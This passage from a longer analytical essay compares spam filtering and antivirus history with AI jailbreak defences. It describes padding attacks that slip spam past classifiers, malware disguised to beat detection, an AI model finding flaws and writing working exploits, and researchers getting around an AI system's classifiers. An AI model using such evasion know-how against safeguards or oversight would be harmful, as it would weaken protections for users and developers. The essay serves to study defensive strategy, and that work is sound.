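Graham's filter treats a message as spam if P, its estimated probability of being spam, is above 0.9. In Graham's mail, the word "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. With no other evidence, a message containing both would have a P of (0.97 × 0.99) / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01), or 0.9997.

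Graham reported that this *Bayesian filter* missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. Odd spellings now worked against spammers. Honest people never used them, so the filter soon learned to treat them as stronger evidence of spam than the normal spellings. Graham thought spammers could beat such a filter only by making their messages look just like the recipient's ordinary mail, which is hard to do with a sales pitch.

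### Padding with innocent words

The formula also suggests a way to attack the filter. If the spammer adds one word with a probability of 0.01 to the message above, its score falls from 0.9997 to 0.97. A second such word brings it down to 0.25, well below the threshold.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well this works. They trained two filters, one Bayesian and one *maximum entropy*, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate mail. A maximum entropy filter chooses its word weights to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. They then calculated how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through.

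| How the attacker chose words | Words needed, Bayesian | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages sent to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| From public texts and old spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| By testing until enough words worked | 59 | 20 | About 3,000 to 4,000 |
| By testing for the best words | 29 | 9 | About 62,000 to 69,000 |

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter. But it gave some innocent words very large weights, so an attacker who could test messages needed only nine words to get spam past it. A company that judged the filters by their record against ordinary spammers would have chosen the one more vulnerable to a determined attacker.

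Retraining on padded messages almost completely repaired both filters. Under the strongest attack, the maximum entropy filter had lost 99.9% of its ability to block spam. After retraining, the amount of spam it blocked was within 0.2% of the original. However, the padding in the training messages and the final test came from the same list of 1,000 words. Lowd and Meek could only hope that defenders would retrain faster than spammers found new words. Public jailbreaks changed slowly enough for weekly retraining to keep up.

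### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had already described the contest as a game. The spammer changes a message x into A(x) and receives

(value of getting A(x) past the filter) − W(x, A(x))

where W is the cost of the changes. The spammer's best strategy is to make the cheapest change that works, or to give up if even that costs more than it earns. For example, there is no point in altering an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes. In the experiments, blocking an honest message cost it between 10 and 1,000 times as much as missing a spam message.

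Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on mail from a linguistics discussion list, which included 481 spam messages. An ordinary Bayesian filter missed 94 of them. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that predicted which changes would be worthwhile for the spammer and adjusted for them. It missed only 93. The new filter did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

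The new filter didn't need examples of padded spam, but its developers had to specify the spammer's options, costs and strategy. AI developers would struggle to do the same for jailbreaks, because people can disguise a request in so many ways.

When the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other, they never reached a stable balance. The spammer added innocent words until the filter learned to associate them with spam, then stopped. Once the filter began to classify the words as innocent again, the spammer went back to them, so the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Dritsoula et al. (2017) still described finding the best classifier against a realistic adaptive attacker as an open problem.

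### Judging the sender

Providers also began to judge messages by their sender. Blacklists of computers that had sent spam made it hard for spammers to use their own machines, so they turned to *botnets*, which are networks of hijacked computers. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated a botnet called Storm. About 81% of the nearly 41,000 hijacked computers they observed appeared on a single blacklist at some point. Most were already listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and the rest were typically added about an hour and a half after receiving them.

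Spammers responded to content filters by automatically varying each message and sending more messages. Kanich and colleagues thought that years of this had changed how spammers worked but had not significantly changed the problem of spam.

Sender authentication makes it harder to forge an address. A domain's owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and add a digital signature to each message, and the receiving provider checks both. According to Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)*, Google introduced requirements in February 2024 for anyone who sends at least 5,000 emails a day to Gmail users. Leave Me Alone, an email-management company, writes that Google wants senders to authenticate their mail and keep spam complaints below 0.1%. These checks work however a spammer words a message, but they confirm only where it came from, so a dishonest sender can still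 pass them.

Complaints also provide far more training data than Graham's collection of 8,000 messages did. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reports that a language model trained on spam, phishing and malware helped Gmail block 20% more spam. The model also reviewed 1,000 times as many user-reported messages each day as before. *Phishing* means tricking people into giving away passwords, money or other valuable information.

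### What a 99.9% block rate leaves out

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If the rate were exactly 99.9%, about 10,000 spam messages would get through every minute, or 14 million a day. Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users in December 2024, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, so the average user would get about one of these messages every six months.

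Google reports in a security paper that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from day to day. So years of blocking bulk attacks have probably produced defences that also stop many variants of them.

The true block rate may be lower than reported, because nobody can count the scams that both the filter and the recipient mistook for honest mail. Google also reports that users complained about 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Fewer scams may have arrived, but part of the drop could be that people recognised fewer of them. The block rate also counts every message equally, whether it is an advert for a fake watch or a fake $100,000 invoice sent to a company. It doesn't measure how much honest mail the filter blocks by mistake.

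### How little a spammer earns

To measure how much money spam made, Kanich and colleagues changed the links in some of the Storm botnet's advertisements. Over 26 days, Storm sent nearly 350 million messages that linked to the researchers' harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Only 28 people tried to buy something, about one for every 12 million messages. Their orders would have been worth $2,731.88.

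A spammer who kept half of this revenue could afford to pay only about $4 to send a million messages, while hired spammers reportedly charged just under $80. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators avoided this fee by advertising for themselves. With margins this thin, even a small extra cost could make a campaign unprofitable. Kanich and colleagues warned against generalising from a single botnet, but their results explain how an imperfect filter can still discourage spammers.

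Defenders can also disrupt the business behind spam. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) described a study that traced payments for spam-advertised goods. Spammers could cheaply replace a blocked web address or server, but three banks handled the payments for 95% of the goods. The Norwegian parent of one bank confirmed that it had stopped working with the customer concerned.

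Cutting off payments works no matter how well spammers disguise their messages, but it is not a complete solution either. Virus Bulletin pointed out that spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before and that much spam didn't sell anything directly. Phishers, for instance, don't need a bank to process card payments.

### Business email compromise

In *business email compromise*, a criminal poses as someone the victim does business with, such as a manager or supplier, and asks for a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion. The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint, compared with about $1,100 for complaints filed under phishing and spoofing. Storm would have had to send roughly 16 billion advertisements to make $123,000 in sales at the rate Kanich and colleagues measured.

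One successful email can therefore pay for days of research on a single company. The criminal can also avoid most of the signals that expose bulk spammers. The blacklist in the Storm study recorded computers that had sent mail to *spam traps*, addresses that defenders set up to catch spammers, but someone who writes only to one company's accountant is unlikely to hit a trap. A single message can't generate thousands of complaints. If the criminal has broken into a supplier's account, the email will pass authentication. A request to pay an invoice may also look just like the recipient's ordinary mail, which Graham said spam would have to do to beat his filter.

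Such emails take less work to write with language models. Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could use a language model to turn a list of innocent words into plausible sentences. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* describes criminals using chat tools to imitate the tone and vocabulary of a particular company's leaders and add details that fit the company. A criminal could once send either a few carefully researched messages or millions of crude ones, but AI makes it easier to send many individually tailored ones.

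AI's share of the losses is hard to measure. TrendFlows, citing the law firm Alston & Bird, reports that business email compromise with a confirmed link to AI caused more than $30 million in losses in 2025, or about 1% of the total. The real share may be much higher, because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote an email.

More than 20 years of practice filtering bulk mail has not stopped this kind of fraud, though it may have helped, for example by making addresses harder to forge. The FBI counts complaints and losses, not failed attempts, so its figures can't show what share of these emails the filters stop.

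### How far the comparison applies to AI

Like developers of spam filters, developers of AI safeguards retrain them on new attacks, ban abusive accounts and must avoid turning away honest users. People who use chatbots to mass-produce scams may also face economics similar to spammers', in which case even doubling their costs could wipe out a profit margin like Storm's.

But Dalvi and colleagues could treat a single missed spam message as relatively insignificant, while a developer can't treat a single instance of help towards a biological weapon that way. If a safeguard stopped 99.9% of attempts, the rate Google gives for Gmail, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding within about 700 independent tries.

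AI developers also have a harder time learning about their failures than email providers do. People who receive spam usually recognise it and have a reason to report it. When a jailbreak works, the attacker receives the harmful answer and has no reason to tell the developer.

Chatbot attackers learn faster than early spammers did. According to 150sec, early spammers had no reliable sign of which messages had got through. A chatbot user sees the result immediately, like the attackers in Lowd and Meek's experiment who could test messages on the filter. But those attackers needed thousands of tests, which would be conspicuous from a single chatbot account.

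AI companies have one advantage over email providers. The most dangerous projects usually take many exchanges with a model, which gives the company more chances to notice them, whereas a fraudster may need only one email and a careless reply.

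## The history of malware and software vulnerabilities

Malware is software written to do harm. Petty criminals write most of it, and intelligence agencies a little. Antivirus companies have studied criminals' malware since the 1980s, and states have attacked computers running the antivirus software that resulted. Malware is therefore a closer test of premise 4 than spam, where even the most damaging senders are usually fraudsters.

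### Signatures, disguises and behaviour

Early antivirus programs compared files with a list of *signatures*, sequences of code taken from known malware. MIT Technology Review's *The Antivirus Era Is Over* (2012) describes how companies such as F-Secure and McAfee constantly researched reports of new malware and updated their lists. A good signature rarely matches harmless software. But someone has to catch a piece of malware before the company can write a signature for it.

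Malware writers responded with code that changes its appearance. A *polymorphic* virus encrypts most of itself with a new key each time it spreads. With a 32-bit key, one virus can take more than four billion forms, and no fixed sequence from the encrypted part will match them all. Antivirus companies could still look for the short code that decrypted the rest. *Metamorphic* viruses removed that weakness by rewriting their own instructions as they spread.

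Changing how a virus's code looks doesn't change what the virus does. Antivirus programs began to run suspicious files in a simulated computer and check them again once they had decrypted themselves. *Behavioural* detection looks for actions typical of malware, such as copying itself into other programs or encrypting a user's documents. Many products also use machine-learning detectors trained on large numbers of harmful and harmless files. These methods catch many variants that a signature would miss, much as Peng and colleagues' retrained guard caught variants of known jailbreaks.

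But learned detectors go out of date. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues tested three of them on about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Earlier studies had reported scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Many of those studies mixed apps from different years, so a detector could train on malware newer than the malware in its test. The three detectors did much worse when they were trained on the first year's apps and tested on apps from the next two years. As far as anyone knows, the malware writers weren't trying to beat these detectors, so ordinary changes in malware were enough to weaken them.

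### Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame

In 2012, an analyst at Iran's computer emergency team wrote to Mikko Hypponen, chief research officer of F-Secure, about spying software on Iranian computers that became known as Flame. F-Secure then discovered that it already had samples from 2010 and 2011, which its automated systems had collected but never marked for a closer look. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and a related program called Duqu had also gone undetected for more than a year. Hypponen called Flame a failure for his company and for the antivirus industry.

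The antivirus industry had learned from criminals' malware to look for tricks that the attackers behind Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame didn't need. Criminals scramble their code to evade antivirus signatures, but scrambled code can itself look suspicious and give them away. Stuxnet and Duqu instead used digitally signed components to pass as trustworthy applications, and Flame used ordinary programming libraries that made it look like a business database.

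Hypponen also argued that consumer antivirus products can stop common malware, such as programs that steal banking passwords, but can't protect well against states with large budgets. These states use flaws that antivirus companies don't know about. As far as he could tell, they had also tested their malware against all the relevant products before releasing it. He recommended that organisations facing such attacks use several layers of defence, including lists of approved programs and monitoring of network traffic.

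This defence of the products is fair, because home users mostly need protection from criminals, and a product strict enough to stop an intelligence agency would probably raise too many false alarms. But if Hypponen is right, years of practice on common malware had not produced reliable protection against the strongest attackers, as we would expect if premise 4 is true.

In *The Failure of Anti-Virus Companies to Catch Military Malware* (2012), the security writer Bruce Schneier disputed part of this explanation. He pointed out that all malware writers test their work against antivirus products (reported in Softpedia's *The expert believes that all developers test their malware against antivirus software*, 2012). He thought military malware differs in spreading slowly and quietly, which gives antivirus companies little reason to make it a priority.

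The two explanations suggest different lessons for AI companies. If malware went undetected mainly because attackers could test it in private, a company gains a lot by keeping its classifiers on its own servers, where it can watch attackers test against them. If malware went undetected mainly because it infected few computers, the company also needs to investigate strange requests that hardly anyone makes. Stuxnet counts somewhat against this second explanation, which is Schneier's, since it infected more than 100,000 computers and still went unnoticed for over a year.

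Despite these failures, antivirus products may sometimes block a state's malware as a routine infection, in which case the victim may never learn who sent it.

### Whether flaws run out

Malware often depends on flaws in the software it attacks. If finding and fixing these flaws gradually exhausts the supply, then years of doing so should protect against strong attackers too.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that repairs were reducing the supply of flaws. He argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If people find flaws in a program as quickly in its tenth year as in its first, ten years of repairs have hardly reduced the supply. Repairs can also put users at risk, because attackers learn about a flaw when it is announced, before every user has installed the fix.

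In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) examined whether the rate of reported security flaws declined over time in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years and worked out when each reported flaw had entered the code. About 61% of the lines in the latest version dated from before this period and had not changed since, and 62% of the reported flaws were present at the start. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which people reported these old flaws fell, though slowly. The old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

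So Rescorla's constant rate didn't fit this carefully maintained program. The evidence for this is the trend over time. The two percentages are too similar to suggest that old code had fewer reported flaws per line than new code. The code that developers added or changed for each version had from zero to 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines (at most about one in 30,000 lines). The researchers expected these figures to rise as people reported more flaws.

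*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, from 1998 to 2020, and added nine years of data on the Firefox web browser. It concluded that both programs had become more secure, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from removing old flaws.

But reports can also become rarer because fewer people are working on the problem. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, a related program. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. Likewise, an AI company can't interpret a drop in jailbreak reports without knowing how many people were looking for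 jailbreaks.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the developer doesn't know about. Spies and criminals value zero-days because no fix exists. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined how long zero-days last, using a private collection with data from 2002 to 2016.

On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. If flaws became public at a constant rate, half would be public within about 4.8 years, close to the 60-month half-life in the earlier table on saving jailbreaks. CyberScoop reports that other people found 0.87% of the same flaws within 90 days, 5.7% within a year and 40% within 14 years.

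Many professionals and hobbyists were looking for flaws during this period, but together they had only about a 1 in 18 chance of exposing any given flaw in the collection each year. Suppose an attacker has ten such flaws and the chances are independent. After a year, there is a 56% chance that nobody else has found any of them. Even after 14 years, at least one is almost certainly still secret, although software updates may have made it useless.

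The collection probably contained flaws that were harder to find than average, because skilled people had built it for use in attacks. It is therefore a good sample for judging what strong attackers have, though a poor sample of all flaws. Ablon and Bogart could compare the collection only with public discoveries, so their figures would not include cases where another government had secretly found the same flaw. Such secret discoveries would not have helped the software's developer.

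### Removing a whole class of flaw

Defenders have had more success when they removed the cause of many flaws at once. A large share of serious flaws are *memory-safety* errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The stack overflows that Anderson discussed are one example. Programmers must prevent these errors themselves in C and C++, while languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them automatically.

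Google increasingly wrote new code for its Android operating system in memory-safe languages, without rewriting most of the old code. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 to 85, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 35%. The share fell further to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025.

Changing only the new code worked because people kept finding and fixing flaws in the old code, while programmers added far fewer new ones. In the flaw-discovery model, a steady supply of new flaws eventually offsets the repairs. Google slowed the rate at which new flaws were added, which public attacks alone could not have done.

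Removing a class of flaw also protects against strong attackers, since neither a hobbyist nor an intelligence agency can use a flaw that doesn't exist. Past attacks showed Google which class to remove. Early release could help AI companies in the same way, if they use jailbreaks to find the jailbreaks' common cause and have a way to remove it.

Exploit prices suggest that attacks on the best-protected devices have become more expensive. Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offered up to $3 million for an attack on an iPhone or Android phone in 2019. In 2024, it offered $5 million to $7 million for an attack on an iPhone. Even $5 million is five times RAND's budget limit for an OC3 operation, though an OC4 attacker could pay it. But prices also rise when more governments want to buy, and a buyer can spread the cost of one exploit over many operations. These prices predate the AI systems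 that can now find and exploit flaws by themselves.

### Old flaws that AI found

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar models.

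*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method for finding security flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a flaw. The model could read the code, run the program and test whether suspected flaws were real. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers assigned different files to different copies of the model, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked each report.

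| Software | Age of flaw | What an attacker could do | Search effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Crash a computer over a network | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Take full control of a file server over a network | Several hours, hundreds of files |
| FFmpeg, a video-processing library | 16 years | Crash the program; more would be difficult | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |

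The two searches with known costs also found many other flaws. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would find it. Even the full cost is small by RAND's measure. The FFmpeg search would roughly fit the budget of an OC2 attacker, a single capable professional, if that attacker had access to the model.

OpenBSD's developers added the affected feature in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's data begin. The flaw therefore stayed hidden for most of the period they studied and for two more decades. They measured a real decline, but only in flaws that people could find at the time.

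According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools ran a faulty line of code in FFmpeg five million times without catching the error. The error appears only when a video frame has far more sections than any normal video would use, so the tests ran the line without triggering it. Bishop's estimate assumed that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often the program runs the faulty code. That assumption fails when an attacker can choose an input that ordinary use almost never produces.

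The FreeBSD flaw was relatively simple, yet people had overlooked it for 17 years. Carlini and colleagues conclude from this that a model can search nearly every important file, including those people skip because they assume someone has already checked them.

Firefox had also seemed to be getting safer. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have found more partly because it searched harder, but the result shows that a low rate of discovery can rise quickly when a better search tool becomes available.

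Earlier scrutiny still seems to have helped. Carlini and colleagues write that almost all the trivial flaws in heavily audited software were gone, which made such software a good test of the AI model. In the flaw-discovery model, weak attackers likewise remove class A and leave most of class B.

### When weak attackers become strong

Mythos Preview also let people without formal security training produce exploits. Some Anthropic engineers with no such training asked it one evening to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. In a test on known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Its ability to write exploits came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, not from training specifically for that task.

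Hobbyists can become much stronger just by getting access to a better model, so a company that judges its attackers by the skill they showed last year could badly underestimate them after a single model release. But the case for early deployment treats low-stakes and high-stakes attackers as different groups who arrive at different times.

Some older defences withstood the stronger attacker. Mythos Preview found several flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach over a network, but Linux's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. But when it started with an ordinary user's access to the computer, it combined two to four flaws into a working attack in nearly a dozen cases.

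Memory-safe languages also helped, but some code has to bypass their checks. The AI model Mythos Preview found a memory error in software that separates customers' programs on a shared computer and was written in a memory-safe language. The error was in code that had to bypass those checks to communicate with the hardware. The model could probably have used the error to crash the host computer, but it did not produce an exploit that took control of the host.

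Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that impose a hard barrier from those that mainly make an attack tedious. They expect the second kind to become much weaker, because AI systems can work through tedious steps quickly and in large numbers. A jailbreak defence that only doubles an attacker's search time is probably closer to the second kind.

### Disputed counts and slow repairs

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws and criticised the company for withholding details. Much more data has since become available. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to developers, who had patched 629, or about 12%.

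VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on vulnerabilities, gave a less flattering account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It credited Anthropic with finding 442 officially catalogued flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks using only two of them. This suggests that not every finding is an emergency, but it is weak evidence about state attackers, who try to keep their attacks secret. Most of Anthropic's findings also remain unpublished.

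Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. A sharp rise in duplicates is therefore not evidence of how often outsiders find the same flaws, although VulnCheck interpreted it as a sign that they were doing so. Such evidence would matter for the debate about depletion, because frequent rediscovery suggests that the supply of flaws is limited.

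The best evidence that good maintenance can remove nearly all of a program's flaws comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) describes how hours of checking reduced five "confirmed" findings by Anthropic's Mythos to one low-severity flaw. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers later assessed 25 of another 34 reports, rejecting 19 as not vulnerabilities and rating the other six as low in severity. Either curl has few serious flaws left or Anthropic's current tools cannot find those that remain.

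Curl doesn't seem typical. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws from Project Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from its open-source scans by October. More than 33,000 of them were rated high or critical severity.

Developers now receive so many reports that they have more trouble fixing flaws than learning about them. In May, Anthropic said that fixing a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average, and that some volunteer developers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Premise 3 assumes that an AI company fixes each weakness it finds. A sudden increase in capable attackers could also make those fixes much harder, even if every attacker reported what they found.

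### Software patches and model training

A programmer can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, change them, and check that the original attack no longer works. Still, about 7% of security fixes in open-source software don't completely remove the flaw, and nearly 5% harm the program in some other way. An AI developer, however, usually has no particular line to correct. Retraining makes a kind of answer less likely, and the developer has to estimate from samples how widely the change applies.

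Fixes also last more reliably in software than in AI models. A new version of a program normally includes most of the old code, and so most of the old fixes, whereas a model trained from scratch needs its safety training again. No method yet prevents jailbreaks in general the way a memory-safe language prevents many memory errors. The closest equivalent is a design that stops anything an agent reads from changing its plan, but such designs suit only some tasks.

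In other respects, AI companies have an easier job than software vendors. A software patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. In open-source projects, the repaired code may be public for weeks or months before users receive the update. Mythos Preview makes this delay more dangerous. When Carlini and colleagues had it try to exploit 40 known Linux flaws, it succeeded with more than half. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own servers can update a classifier for everyone at once without showing attackers what has changed.

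Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders a powerful model before the public had one, so they could find software flaws without waiting for weaker attackers to reveal them. But Anthropic planned to launch its own new safeguards with a less dangerous Claude Opus model and refine them before releasing models as capable as Mythos, a plan that relied on premise 4. Anthropic still had to add a new classifier within weeks of Fable 5's public release in June, after Amazon's researchers found a way around the existing ones. Practice on the earlier model may have prevented worse failures, but no published comparison shows how much it helped.
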